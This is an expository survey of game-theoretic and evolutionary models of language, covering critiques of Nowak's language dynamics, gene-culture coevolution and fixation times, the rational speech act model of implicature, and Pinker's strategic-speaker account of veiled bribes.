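In *Conceptual and empirical problems with game theoretic approaches to language evolution* (2014), Watumull and Hauser argued that game theory had explained much about fighting, mating and cooperation but nothing about how or why language evolved. They mainly criticized the work of Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi from 2001 and 2002.

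Watumull and Hauser object most strongly to treating language as communication. They use "language" to mean the system in the brain that builds and interprets sentences, and "evolution" to mean the biological evolution of that system. Communication is one of its uses, and a model may show that a use is beneficial, but the system had to exist first. The models also start with children who can imitate signals in a sophisticated way, which no other primate can do. Watumull and Hauser say such models show, at best, how a system spreads once it exists.

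This objection is right about origins. The simulated individuals in the 1999 model can learn arbitrary signals from the first generation, and the model doesn't explain how they acquired that ability. Historical texts can't help explain it, since speakers of Old English had the same capacity for language as people today. But the objection doesn't apply to the cultural question of how people who already have the capacity come to share one language. Watumull and Hauser are right that this is the wrong question for modelling the language faculty, but a community's shared vocabulary needs an explanation too. Nowak and his colleagues invited the confusion by using one set of equations for both questions.

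Watumull and Hauser also find the numbers arbitrary. They argue that no evidence determines how likely a speaker is to use a given sound for a given meaning, and that other choices would give different but equally plausible results. This criticism is only partly fair, because the theorem about which vocabularies are evolutionarily stable doesn't depend on any such choice, and the formula for the coherence threshold holds for every overlap between grammars. But whether a real population is above the threshold does depend on the overlap, which nobody has measured.

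Researchers have since estimated selection strengths from texts, but these are not the missing payoffs. The estimate for *lit* combines the effects of rhyme, prestige, ease of learning and anything else that made people prefer it, whereas a signalling game would give *lit* and *lighted* the same payoff because listeners understand both. In the language game, a new form is also at a disadvantage while few people know it. In the model of Guerrero Montero and colleagues, a favoured form has the same advantage whether it is rare or common: apart from chance, the ratio of its share to its rival's grows by the same factor in every generation. Based on the games, one would expect a form's advantage to grow as it spreads, but none of these tests looked for that.

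The critics also object that fitness belongs to organisms, not to pairs of sounds and meanings. The work on historical texts answers this objection, because a replicator equation needs only variants that people copy at different rates, such as *snuck* and *sneaked*.

They add that the models reward only accurate transmission, although people also use language to persuade, deceive, negotiate or just chat, and ambiguity can be useful. Krieger's later simulations of speakers and listeners with different interests address part of this criticism, but they leave out, for example, hints that both sides understand and neither wants to state openly.

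Watumull and Hauser claim that the models had led to no empirical studies. Nowak took part in the 2007 study of verbs, but it does not contradict the claim because it contains no game. In 2002, Solan and colleagues had compared a game model with the number of the world's languages, though only indirectly. Since 2014, Kauhanen has compared a replicator-mutator equation with the vowels of Michigan teenagers, and Krieger has compared simulations with the history of English intensifiers. These two comparisons make the claim out of date, but both used existing data, which the models matched only roughly, and neither concerns the origin of language.

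Watumull and Hauser accept some uses of game theory. They approve of an experimentally tested model of indirect speech, and they suggest modelling how different devices for acquiring language might compete, with artificial agents as a test. Hurford's 1989 contest between Imitators, Calculators and Saussureans was a simple version of this, although his learners acquired only a vocabulary, not a grammar.

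## Since 2009: whether genes can keep pace with changing languages

Watumull and Hauser complained mainly that the game models explain how languages spread but not how the capacity for language evolved. Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi had included an equation for the capacity too, near the end of their 2002 review, but admitted that they knew little about how it behaves.

### Universal grammars in competition

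The language dynamical equation assumes that everybody is born with the same universal grammar. In the extended version people can inherit different ones, each with its own set of candidate grammars and its own learning matrix. Write x(K, i) for the share of people who have universal grammar K and use grammar i. Then

dx(M, j)/dt = Σ_K W(K, M) Σᵢ x(K, i) f(i) T_M(i, j) − φ x(M, j).

- f(i), the payoff of people who use grammar i, and φ, the average payoff, mean the same as in the original equation.
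- W(K, M) is the probability that a child whose parent has K is born with M, because of a genetic mutation.
- T_M(i, j) is the probability that a child born with M acquires grammar j from a parent who uses i.

Mutations are rare and learning errors are common, so the equation has two time scales. Grammars can replace one another many times while the mix of universal grammars hardly changes.

A universal grammar with few candidate grammars makes a shared grammar easy to keep, because children seldom pick the wrong one, but it may leave out the best grammars. For example, memoryless learners who hear 350 sentences can keep a common grammar only if there are at most about 100 half-overlapping candidates. A universal grammar with 200 may include one that is slightly better than the rest, but the population can't settle on it. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language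 and the Language Faculty*, describes this trade-off in a 2001 model by Nowak, Komarova and Niyogi. Selection worked against learners with too many candidates to converge and learners with too few to acquire some of the languages around them. It favoured the largest set that still allowed a shared grammar.

Mitchener and Nowak (2003), in *Competitive Exclusion and Coexistence of Universal Grammars*, studied competition between universal grammars without genetic mutation. In their simplest case, a narrow universal grammar admits only G₁, and a broad one admits G₁ and G₂. Children with the narrow universal grammar always learn G₁, and so will their own children. Their share of the population therefore grows when more than half of the population speaks G₁, because G₁ speakers then do better than average, and shrinks when more than half speaks G₂.

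Suppose that the two grammars overlap by half and that children with the broad universal grammar learn with 90 per cent accuracy. A population made up only of such people settles with 72 per cent using one grammar, as in the earlier example. If that grammar is G₁, the only one the narrow universal grammar allows, a newcomer with the narrow universal grammar has a payoff of 0.86 against an average of 0.80, and the newcomer's descendants take over. If it is G₂, the newcomer's payoff is 0.64 and the descendants die out. If children learn both grammars equally well but with an accuracy below 87.5 per cent, no majority for G₂ can last, and the narrow universal grammar takes over from any starting mixture. If they learn G₂ more accurately than G₁, a majority for G₂ can last even below that level. Accurate learning therefore helps a broad universal grammar survive only while most people use a grammar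 that the narrow one excludes.

Biologists call this kind of change the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. A skill that everyone first has to learn becomes inborn because individuals who need less experience to acquire it do better. Mitchener and Nowak suggest that human universal grammar may once have allowed many more grammars and narrowed as parts of the popular grammars became innate.

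They also let a universal grammar with n candidate grammars compete against n specialists, one for each grammar. The generalist cannot win, since the specialist in whichever grammar is most common can always invade. They argue that generalists decline in every mixed population, which is too strong, because specialists in a grammar that hardly anyone speaks do worse than everybody else. Ecologists study a similar contest between animals that live on one food and animals that eat anything, except that a food becomes scarcer as more animals eat it, while a grammar becomes more useful as more people speak it.

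Two universal grammars can coexist if some grammars are ambiguous. In one of Mitchener and Nowak's examples, speakers of G₁ score 0.4 with each other, 0.6 with speakers of G₂ and 0.7 with speakers of G₃, while speakers of G₂ and G₃ score 0.2 with each other. Neither universal grammar disappears, because speakers of G₁ do well when they are rare and can communicate fairly well with both other groups, but badly when they are common and mostly meet each other.

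In all these cases the grammars stay the same while the universal grammars compete. A population that has settled on G₁ keeps it long enough for the narrow universal grammar to spread.

### How long a gene takes to spread

Geneticists' standard approximation for this time is 2 ln(2N)/s generations, where N is the number of people and s is the gene's advantage. On average, someone with one copy of the gene has 1 + s times as many children as someone without it, and someone with two copies has 1 + 2s times as many.

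The formula comes from the ratio of new to old copies of a gene. Each person carries two copies, so a population of N people has 2N. A new variant starts as a single copy, at a ratio of about 1 to 2N, and has almost replaced the old one when a single old copy remains, at a ratio of about 2N to 1. The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of about (2N)². It grows by a factor of about eˢ each generation, so the spread takes about 2 ln(2N)/s generations. For 10,000 people, ln(2N) is about 9.9.

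| Advantage of one copy | Generations to spread | Years, at 25 per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 19,800 | 495,000 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 5,000 |

The size of the population matters much less than the advantage. Ten times as many people would add only 460 generations to the second row. The figure of 10,000 is realistic for early humans. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, put the effective population at no more than 10,000 to 15,000. (The effective population is the size of a freely mixing group that would evolve in the same way, and it is usually much smaller than a headcount.)

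The approximation assumes that a gene's advantage stays constant for the whole period, however many people carry it. It also counts only genes that survive their first generations, when a gene can disappear because a few carriers have no children. By the formula in de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), *Analysis of Mutation and Fixation for Language*, a new gene with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the population. A gene with no advantage has a far smaller chance, and if it spreads by drift, it takes about 4N generations, or a million years.

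Languages change much faster than this. Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues (2012) note in *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* that the Indo-European family, which includes English, Russian and Hindi, diverged from a common source in less than 10,000 years. An English irregular verb of medium frequency has a half-life of about 2,000 years, so 25 half-lives pass in 50,000 years. A feature of a language could easily disappear long before a gene that helped children learn it had spread.

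### A moving target

In *Language as shaped by the brain*, Christiansen and Chater (2008) used this mismatch to argue that languages have adapted to human brains much more than brains have to languages. In 2009 they and Florencia Reali tested the idea in simulations.

In their 2009 model, a language is a list of features, each with two possible values, such as verb-first and verb-last. For each feature, a learner has a gene that favours one value, favours the other or is neutral. Learners guess each feature's value until they get it right. With a neutral gene, both guesses are equally likely. With a biased gene, the learner guesses the favoured value with a high probability, typically 95 per cent. Only the fastest learners reproduce, and their offspring occasionally carry a random mutation.

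Christiansen, Reali and Chater had published an earlier version of the model, with more of the numbers, in a conference paper, *The Baldwin Effect Works for Functional, but Not Arbitrary, Features of Language*. In it, 100 learners learned a language with 20 features, and the faster half reproduced. Half of the genes were neutral at the start, and the mutation rate was 1 per cent. When the language stayed fixed, more than 95 per cent of the better learners' genes matched it after 51 generations. With other settings, the time ranged from 23 to 1,045 generations, but the genes always adapted.

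Then they let the language change. Each feature had a 10 per cent chance of random change per generation, and the learners' genes also had some influence on its direction. The genes now failed to adapt unless they accounted for at least half of that influence, and even then adaptation took 835 generations. Christiansen and colleagues concluded that genes would have had to shape the language strongly from the very beginning, which leaves little for later adaptation to explain. Smith reports that in the 2009 simulations even modest rates of change were enough for neutral genes to take over.

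Both genetic adaptation and language change are unrealistically fast in these simulations. Real genes do not adapt to 20 features in 51 generations, or 1,300 years, and languages do not change a tenth of their features every 25 years, but what matters is the ratio between the two speeds. In the conference paper a feature lasts ten generations on average, and the genes need about five times as long to adapt. A feature with a half-life of 2,000 years lasts about 115 generations on average, and a gene with a 1 per cent advantage needs 17 times as long to spread. The simulation therefore makes adaptation to such features look easier than it was, though it makes adaptation to a feature that persists for 100,000 years look much too hard.

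Baronchelli and colleagues used the same kind of learner to ask why languages differ so much when the people who speak them are biologically so alike. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and of Europeans separated at least 40,000 years ago, yet Aboriginal Australians learn English readily. In the simulations, a population evolved for 500 or 1,000 generations and then split in two. If languages changed slowly, each group's genes adapted to its own language and the groups diverged genetically. If languages changed fast, neutral genes predominated in both groups and the groups stayed alike, much as real human populations have.

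Neutral genes did even better against specialised genes when some individuals had to learn the neighbouring group's language. In another set of runs, the language was fixed at first and changed faster and faster over 2,000 generations. The genes adapted to the early language, but the adaptation then disappeared. Baronchelli and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that everyone's genes still carry adaptations to an unchanging early language.

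### What the genes could still adapt to

These results depend partly on how the learners guess. A neutral learner needs two guesses per feature on average. A learner with a 95 per cent bias needs 1.05 guesses if the bias is right and 20 if it is wrong, so the bias saves about one guess or adds 18. It reduces the average number of guesses only if the language has the favoured value more than 95 per cent of the time. This threshold always equals the strength of the bias. Under these assumptions, selection is unlikely to favour a gene for a feature that changes back and forth.

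Bart de Boer and Bill Thompson pointed out this imbalance and removed it. Smith reports that, for a wide range of settings, moderate rates of language change then had little effect on whether specialised genes took over. The outcome also depended on population size and on how much a few biased learners could influence the language. This is probably the strongest reply to the moving-target argument. The argument still holds for features that change very quickly, but the general claim that genes can't follow a changing language depended on a penalty for wrong guesses that nobody had measured. The model of Baronchelli and colleagues applies the same penalty to its learners.

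In an earlier reply, a 2008 commentary summarised in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Andreas Wilke and co-authors conceded more. They agreed that languages have mostly adapted to brains, but thought it misguided to rule out adaptations specific to language in advance.

Defenders of the moving-target argument also accept that genes can adapt to some features of language. In a second simulation, Christiansen and colleagues had 100 learners talk in random pairs. A pair could communicate only if the same value predominated in both of their languages, and they benefited more when they shared more features. The genes adapted within 33 to 269 generations, even when all of them were neutral at first. Christiansen and colleagues call such features functional because they help communication, and expect that people evolved the ability to learn large vocabularies in this way.

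The comparison between the two simulations is imperfect because they treat language change differently. In the first, a random process kept changing the language that everyone had to learn. In the second, only individual learners made random errors, and the group's majority kept the language stable. The second simulation therefore shows that genes can adapt to a stable feature, but it assumes that useful features are stable. That assumption is reasonable, since people always need to learn a great many words, even if particular words change.

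De Boer worked out how such an adaptation might proceed for vowels. Simulated speakers learn their parents' vowels and then adjust them to be understood by their peers, which pushes the vowels as far apart as the mouth and ear allow. Speakers with a slightly larger vocal range or sharper hearing can keep more vowels distinct, so they communicate better and have more children. The vowels then spread into the new space, and selection continues. No particular vowel has to stay the same, because the need to keep vowels apart drives the change.

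Human anatomy is consistent with this view. *The interaction engine* lists several adaptations for language, including a special nerve supply to the vocal tract and breathing muscles, hearing tuned to the range of speech, brain pathways for vocal imitation, and variants of the gene FOXP2. These all help with speech in any language, without favouring a particular grammar.

### Weak biases and strong regularities

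Simon Kirby, Kenny Smith and Thompson questioned an assumption behind the dispute, that a strong tendency in the world's languages requires a strong tendency in people's genes. A small example shows why the first can exist without the second.

Suppose that a language puts the verb either before or after its object, and that speakers follow their own language's order in nine sentences out of ten. A child hears two sentences from one speaker and then adopts whichever order seems more probable. If both sentences have the same order, the child adopts that order. If the child hears one of each, the evidence balances, and the slightest leaning decides. Give every child a 51 per cent leaning towards verb-last:

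- A verb-last speaker's child switches to verb-first only after hearing two verb-first sentences, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.
- A verb-first speaker's child switches to verb-last after hearing one sentence of each order (18 per cent) or two verb-last sentences (1 per cent), so 19 per cent switch.

If the population starts evenly split, 90 per cent of it uses verb-last order after ten generations, or about 250 years, and the share levels off at 95 per cent. A bias barely detectable in any individual has made verb-last order nearly universal without any gene having to spread.

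A child with a 98 per cent leaning would make the same choices, because two sentences of the same order still outweigh it, so selection doesn't favour either leaning over the other. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016), in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition*, built a model in which such biases evolve. Smith describes the version with a single feature, in which 100 genes set the strength of each learner's bias and people have more children if they speak the same kind of language as others. When a majority of genes happened to favour one direction, the whole population's language quickly shifted that way. Selection then favoured a bias in the same direction while some children still heard mixed evidence. Once nearly everyone spoke alike, every child heard clear evidence, and a stronger bias brought no advantage. Thompson and colleagues conclude that weak biases should be the default assumption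 wherever people learn from one another.

The conclusion depends on how children choose. If they adopted each order with a probability equal to its plausibility, instead of always adopting the more plausible one, the verb-last share in the example would settle at 51 per cent, the same as the bias. A strong regularity would then need a strong bias, which selection could favour. Culture therefore does not always amplify biases, though Smith says it does so under a fairly wide range of circumstances.

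Researchers have found one candidate for a weak genetic bias in real populations. *Tone and genes* reports that a recent variant of the gene ASPM has a weak negative effect on tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words. This effect is easy to miss because other forces also act on tone.

### One large mutation or many small ones

Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue instead that the essential step in the evolution of language was a single mutation. They reduce universal grammar to little more than one operation, Merge, which combines two units into a set that can itself be combined with other units. Merge joins *the* and *dog*, for example, and then joins the result to *barked*. On their account, only modern humans have Merge, and it was used for thought before communication. They also hold that the time available was too short for more than one such mutation to arise and spread.

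De Boer and colleagues tested this last claim and accepted the rest for the sake of argument, including a window of about 100,000 years. The probability that a mutation shaped history depends on the chance that it arises and the chance that it then spreads. Mutations with large benefits are rare, and in the calculation the probability of an effect of size φ falls off as e^(−αφ), where α is at least 30 and an effect of 1 means twice as many children.

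With α at 30, about one beneficial mutation in ten trillion has an effect of 1 or more. If one arises, it has a 74 per cent chance of spreading. About one in 20 has an effect of 0.1 or more, and a mutation with an effect of 0.1 has a 17 per cent chance of spreading. Ten of these smaller mutations together have roughly the effect of the large one. For ten to spread, something like a thousand beneficial mutations would have to arise, compared with more than ten trillion for the single large one. De Boer and colleagues find that the most likely history has an intermediate number of mutations with effects of around 0.1.

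There was enough time for this history. By the approximation above, a mutation with an effect of 0.1 spreads in about 5,000 years, and several can spread at once. The short follow-up paper adds that the time depends more on the size of the population than on the strength of the effect. That is true of mutations so weak that their spread is mostly due to drift, but for stronger ones the approximation shows that the strength of the effect matters more.

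*All or nothing* (2020) defends the single step on other grounds, arguing that forming a set of two things is the simplest possible operation and cannot be halved. The calculation of de Boer and colleagues doesn't refute this, because a mutation can give the mind the whole operation at once and still have a modest effect on the number of children. A single mutation with an effect of 0.1 would be quite ordinary. The calculation does rule out, for practical purposes, a single mutation with an enormous advantage, and with it the claim that a short window makes such a mutation necessary.

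The gradual history faces the paradox that Perfors described, because the first carrier of a mutation that helps only with communication may have nobody to communicate with. De Boer and colleagues found that a mutation's chance of spreading falls sharply when its advantage depends on how many others share it. The difficulty is smaller if people already learn some kind of language from one another, because someone born with a better ability to learn it benefits at once, as a newcomer with the narrow universal grammar does in a population that speaks G₁.

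This leaves the first step, when there was no language to learn. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that symbolic language and the genetic code were the two hardest steps on the way to a technological society, because a code and the means of interpreting it are each useless without the other. They expect only narrow evolutionary paths through such a bottleneck. In Lewis's game, though, populations with two equally common objects and two signals nearly always evolve a perfect code. If language was a bottleneck, the reason is something this simple game leaves out.

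### When the capacity was in place

The evidence for when people acquired the capacity for language is indirect. *The language faculty that wasn't* reports that researchers typically place the origin of language in the last 100,000 to 200,000 years, and contrasts this with the tens of millions of years over which primate vision developed.

Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues argued in 2025 for a tighter limit. Children from every living population can learn any language, so their ancestors probably had the capacity before the populations separated. Miyagawa and colleagues interpret the genetic evidence as placing the oldest separation about 135,000 years ago, so the capacity must be at least that old. Because a gene takes time to spread, one that everyone had by then must have arisen earlier, about 185,000 years ago if its advantage was 1 per cent and about 140,000 years ago if it was 10 per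 cent.

The inference is open to several objections. Separated populations still exchange genes, so a useful variant could have arisen later in one of them and reached the others. The ASPM variant, only about 6,000 years old, and a variant of another gene, microcephalin, about 37,000 years old, have both spread widely through migration and intermarriage. But they have spread very unevenly, and a gene that every population shares would have needed much more thorough mixing. Separate groups that already spoke could also have adapted in parallel to whatever all languages have in common, such as large vocabularies. Populations usually separate gradually, so any single date for a split is a simplification.

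Even if the date is right, it is a minimum age for the capacity for language. People may have begun to use that capacity much later, or may have been speaking in some form long before. The capacity may not have a single date, because Smith suspects it is a mosaic of traits with different histories. The genes for hearing and breathing control need not be as old as those for learning words.

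## Equilibrium accounts of how people use a shared language

People who share a vocabulary and a grammar still have to work out what others mean. Someone who answers an invitation with "I have to work" has declined it, although the sentence doesn't mention the invitation. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners infer more than the literal meaning. Much of it goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that listeners can do this because they expect speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

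The standard example is the word *some*. If a teacher says "Some of the students passed", people conclude that not all of them did. Literally, the sentence would also be true if everyone had passed. But a teacher who knew that everyone had passed could have said "all", which would have told the listener more. Linguists call such a conclusion an implicature.

Game theorists have turned Grice's argument into signalling games. Benz and Stevens (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics*, compare five families of such models. Unlike the models of Nowak and colleagues, these take the vocabulary as given, and theorists use them to work out what a speaker should say and what a listener should infer in a single exchange.

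### Reasoning from literal meaning

Suppose that either all the students passed or only some did, and that the two are equally likely. The teacher knows which is true and says either "all" or "some". This is Lewis's game with two objects and two signals, except that both players know what the words literally mean and the teacher never says anything false. In Lewis's game, nothing distinguishes a bark from a cough, so reasoning can't choose between the two perfect conventions. Here the teacher can't say "all" when only some passed, which rules out one of those conventions.

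That still leaves two Nash equilibria. In one, the teacher says "all" when everyone passed and "some" otherwise, the listener understands both, and the payoff is 2 out of 2. In the other, the teacher always says "some" and the listener always assumes that everyone passed, for a payoff of 1. Neither player can improve on this second equilibrium by changing strategy alone. If everyone passed, the listener gets it right whichever word the teacher uses, and if only some did, "some" is the only word the teacher can truthfully use. The listener can only guess, because the teacher uses the same word in both situations.

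Prashant Parikh, who pioneered this approach, proposed that people settle on the efficient equilibrium because it stands out. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2014), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, object that he gives no independent explanation of why it stands out.

Other models start from the literal meanings and work towards an equilibrium. Jäger and Ebert, in *Pragmatic Rationalizability*, treat literal meaning as the default interpretation and calculate a series of best responses to it. In Franke (2011), *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation*, a similar procedure is called iterated best response. For the exam results it runs as follows:

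1. A literal listener takes "all" to mean that everyone passed, and guesses on hearing "some".
2. A teacher who expects such a listener says "all" if everyone passed, because "some" would work only half the time. Otherwise the teacher says "some".
3. A listener who expects such a teacher takes "some" to mean that not everyone passed.
4. The teacher's best response to this listener is the same as in step 2, so the reasoning stops at the efficient equilibrium.

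Longer chains can explain less obvious implicatures. If a host says "You may take an apple or a pear", guests understand that they may choose either fruit. By ordinary logic, the sentence would also be true if the host allowed only apples. A model of this example can include three situations (only apples allowed, only pears allowed, either allowed) and two alternatives to the host's sentence, "You may take an apple" and "You may take a pear".

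- A literal listener who hears the apple sentence is left with two situations, but the sentence with *or* fits all three.
- A host who allows only apples therefore chooses the apple sentence. A host who allows either fruit chooses one of the two shorter sentences, since each works half the time, and nobody says *or*.
- A listener who expects this takes the apple sentence to mean only apples, because such a host always uses it and a host who allows either uses it only half the time.
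- A host who allows either fruit can now no longer convey this with a shorter sentence. The sentence with *or* still has a one in three chance, so this host uses it.
- The listener learns to expect that, and takes *or* to mean that either fruit is allowed.

In the fourth step, the listener has to interpret a sentence that no host in the second step would use. Probability theory doesn't determine what to conclude from an event with probability zero, so the argument needs an extra assumption, which here is that the listener falls back on the literal meaning.

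### The rational speech act model

Real speakers don't always choose the best word. The psychologists Frank and Goodman allowed for this in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), which introduced what became the rational speech act model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke set out the model's three layers in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021). Below, s is a situation, u is an utterance, and P(s) is how likely the listener thinks s is beforehand.

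- The literal listener rules out the situations in which u is false: L₀(s | u) is proportional to P(s) if u is true in s, and is 0 otherwise.
- The speaker favours utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right situation with little effort: S₁(u | s) is proportional to exp(α[log L₀(s | u) − C(u)]). C(u) is the cost of the utterance, and a larger α means that the speaker picks the best one more reliably.
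- The pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's habits: L₁(s | u) is proportional to P(s) S₁(u | s).

When α is 1 and utterances cost nothing, the speaker simply chooses each utterance in proportion to L₀(s | u). For the exam results, this gives the following steps:

- On hearing "some", the literal listener considers both situations equally likely.
- If everyone passed, "all" would convey this with probability 1 and "some" with probability ½. The teacher therefore says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. If only some passed, the teacher always says "some".
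- The pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares one-third with 1, and concludes that the probability that everyone passed is ¼.

Bergen and colleagues continue the reasoning with a speaker who expects the pragmatic listener, a listener who expects that speaker, and so on. If a listener who hears "some" gives "all" a probability of p, the next listener gives it p/(2p + 1). The belief in "not all" therefore rises from ½ to ¾ in the first round, then to ⁵⁄₆ and ⁷⁄₈, and approaches 1. A larger α speeds this up. When α is 4, a single round takes the belief to ¹⁷⁄₁₈.

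The basic model stops at the first pragmatic listener, where the speaker's and listener's strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. If the listener guesses each situation with the probability the model assigns to it, the payoff is 1.5 out of 2. It would rise to 1.67 if only the listener changed, always taking "some" to mean "not all", and to 1.75 if only the speaker changed, always saying "all" when everyone passed. The two would reach the efficient equilibrium only if the reasoning continued without end.

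Frank and Goodman tested the model with a simple game. Suppose there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker refers to one of them as "blue". The model's listener gives the blue square a probability of 60 per cent, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". This preference reverses if the listener already thought the speaker was more than one and a half times as likely to mean the blue circle as the blue square, for example because blue circles come up often in conversation.

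The experiment had 745 participants, recruited online in the United States, who each divided 100 points between the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for an object. A second group was told that a speaker had used an unknown word, and bet on which object the speaker meant. Their bets measured how much each object stood out. The third group was told the word and bet on the object. The model's predictions, which used the second group's bets as P(s), had a correlation of 0.99 with the third group's bets.

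That figure overstates the model's success, because many of the predictions are 0 or 100 and follow from the literal meanings of the words, such as the prediction that "circle" won't refer to a square. Without these, the correlation was 0.87, which is still high. The model also doesn't predict which objects stand out, so researchers have to measure this for each new setting.

People might also infer "not all" from "some" out of a habit attached to the word. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested this by varying what the speaker knew. Their 50 participants read, for instance, that Laura had received three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. She said how many she had looked at and that some contained cheques. When she had looked at all three, participants bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, they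 did not. In a second experiment, Laura had looked at two of the letters and said that one contained a cheque. Participants bet less on three cheques than on one, but not significantly less on two than on one.

The experiments show that people interpret the same word differently depending on what the speaker has seen, though the main comparisons leave out answers from participants who didn't accept that Laura's knowledge was limited. The listening matrix in the 1999 model can't represent this difference because it gives each signal a fixed interpretation.

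### Long expressions for unusual meanings

"John has the ability to finish the homework" suggests that John won't finish it, while "John can finish the homework" does not. The two sentences have roughly the same literal meaning, so the literal listener in the rational speech act model interprets them the same way. The speaker then never has a reason to prefer the longer one, and the pragmatic listener learns nothing extra from its use.

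Bergen and colleagues describe the problem as a signalling game with a common and a rare meaning, and a short and a long expression. In the efficient equilibrium, the short expression goes with the common meaning and the long one with the rare meaning. In a wasteful equilibrium, the pairing is reversed, and in another, everybody always uses the short expression. In an earlier experiment, people who were new to such a code and played only once tended to find the efficient equilibrium.

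Evolutionary models can explain how a population comes to use short words for common meanings. Bergen and colleagues point out that selection can't explain their result, because it has no time to act within a single round. They suggest that speakers and listeners are unsure of the exact literal meanings and settle them while reasoning about each other.

Suppose that the common meaning comes up two times in three and the long expression takes one more unit of effort. A speaker considers what would happen if the listener took the long expression in a narrower sense that identified the meaning for certain. For the rare meaning, this would raise the listener's chance of being right from one-third to 1, which is worth log 3, or 1.1 units, in the model. For the common meaning, the chance would rise from two-thirds to 1, which is worth only 0.4 units. The long expression is therefore worth the extra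 effort only for the rare meaning, and a listener who realises this will interpret it that way.

### The veiled bribe

In the exam example, the teacher wants the listener to know the truth. In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee studied exchanges in which the speaker may not want to be understood too clearly. They asked why people hint at bribes, threats and sexual invitations when they could state them openly.

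A police officer has stopped a driver for running a red light. The driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt or honest, and can stay silent, offer $50 openly, or say something like "Maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here".

| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't bribe | Traffic ticket | Traffic ticket |
| Bribe openly | Go free | Arrest for bribery |
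| Hint at a bribe | Go free | Traffic ticket |

The hint combines the best outcome in each column. A corrupt officer understands it and takes the money, while an honest one may understand it just as well but couldn't prove bribery in court.

Let the bribe cost c₀, the ticket c₁ and an arrest c₂, and let q be the share of honest officers. An open bribe has an expected cost of qc₂ + (1 − q)c₀, which is less than the cost of a ticket only if q is below (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀). If the bribe is $50, the ticket $100 and an arrest costs the driver $1,000, this threshold is about 5 per cent. A hint has an expected cost of qc₁ + (1 − q)c₀. If one officer in five is honest, staying silent costs $100, while an open bribe costs $240 on average and a hint $60.

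Hinting is not always the driver's best choice. If honest and corrupt officers react in the same way, and their chance of acting on a remark rises in proportion to how direct it is, the driver's expected cost changes linearly with directness, so either silence or an open bribe is always best. A hint can be best if corrupt officers act on vaguer remarks than honest ones do. Pinker and colleagues think this is realistic because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remarks, and an officer who arrests one of them may face a charge of false arrest.

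The calculation has no generations, inheritance or copying. Strictly speaking, it has no equilibrium either, because only the driver chooses, while the officers' thresholds and the share of honest officers are fixed. If guilty drivers all adopted the same phrase, innocent drivers would probably avoid it, and honest officers could safely act on it. Explaining how phrases lose their deniability in this way would require a population that changes over time, like the one in Krieger's simulations of exaggerated words.

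The same reasoning applies even when nobody risks arrest. A diner without a reservation who hints at a bribe to the head waiter ("I was hoping you might have a cancellation") avoids an awkward moment if the waiter refuses. Pinker and colleagues attribute the awkwardness to a clash between two kinds of relationship. The waiter normally has authority over the tables, but an open bribe treats the diner and the waiter as trading partners.

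Pinker and colleagues also wanted to explain why people hint when the meaning is obvious. They write that the deniability of a hint "doesn't have to be plausible, only possible". If Harry invites Sally to come up and see his etchings and she declines, both know that she has turned down a sexual invitation. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she was too naive to understand him, and Harry may wonder whether Sally thinks he was too obtuse to notice the refusal. If he had asked her directly for sex, each would know that the other knew, which economists call common knowledge, and they could no longer act as if they were only friends.

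This last part is a hypothesis about psychology and doesn't follow from the payoff table. *Communication and deniability* notes that speakers can always deny what they implied, but that some denials are far more credible than others. In *The puzzle of indirect speech*, Terkourafi disputes the separation of hints from politeness. Pinker replied in *Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation* that the theory supplements the older ones, which treat indirectness as purely cooperative. People can also have both motives. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* gives the example of a friend who says "You don't look happy" to avoid the bluntness of "You look sad".

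Lee and Pinker named the theory "strategic speaker" in a follow-up, *Rationales for Indirect Speech*. Watumull and Hauser approved of this model of indirect speech. Their approval is consistent with their objections to the evolutionary models, since a model of a single exchange doesn't have to explain where language came from.

### How the two kinds of theory differ

Nowak's two kinds of model both explain behaviour by payoffs, and both literatures use the word "equilibrium", so the two are easy to confuse.

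| | Models of a single exchange | Evolutionary models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held fixed | What the words literally mean, and what the speaker knows and wants | The gain from being understood, and how people learn |
| Varies | What the speaker says and what the listener infers | The share of the population that uses each vocabulary or grammar |
| Who adjusts | A person who thinks about another person | A population, as some members leave more children or attract more imitators |
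| Payoff | What the speaker and listener want from this exchange | The number of children or imitators |
| Equilibrium | Neither player would gain by changing alone | The shares stay the same |
| Path and duration | An order of reasoning, with no duration | Part of the theory, in generations or rounds of copying |

The definitions of equilibrium often pick out the same outcomes. If everybody uses the same one-to-one vocabulary, nobody gains by changing, and without learning errors the share of people using each vocabulary stays constant. With learning errors, the definitions can pick out different outcomes. In the example of two half-overlapping grammars and 90 per cent learning accuracy, the population settles with 72 per cent using one grammar. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the other 28 per cent would all do better if they switched. The rational speech act model doesn't reach a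 Nash equilibrium either, because its speakers choose imperfectly and its listeners reason for only a few steps.

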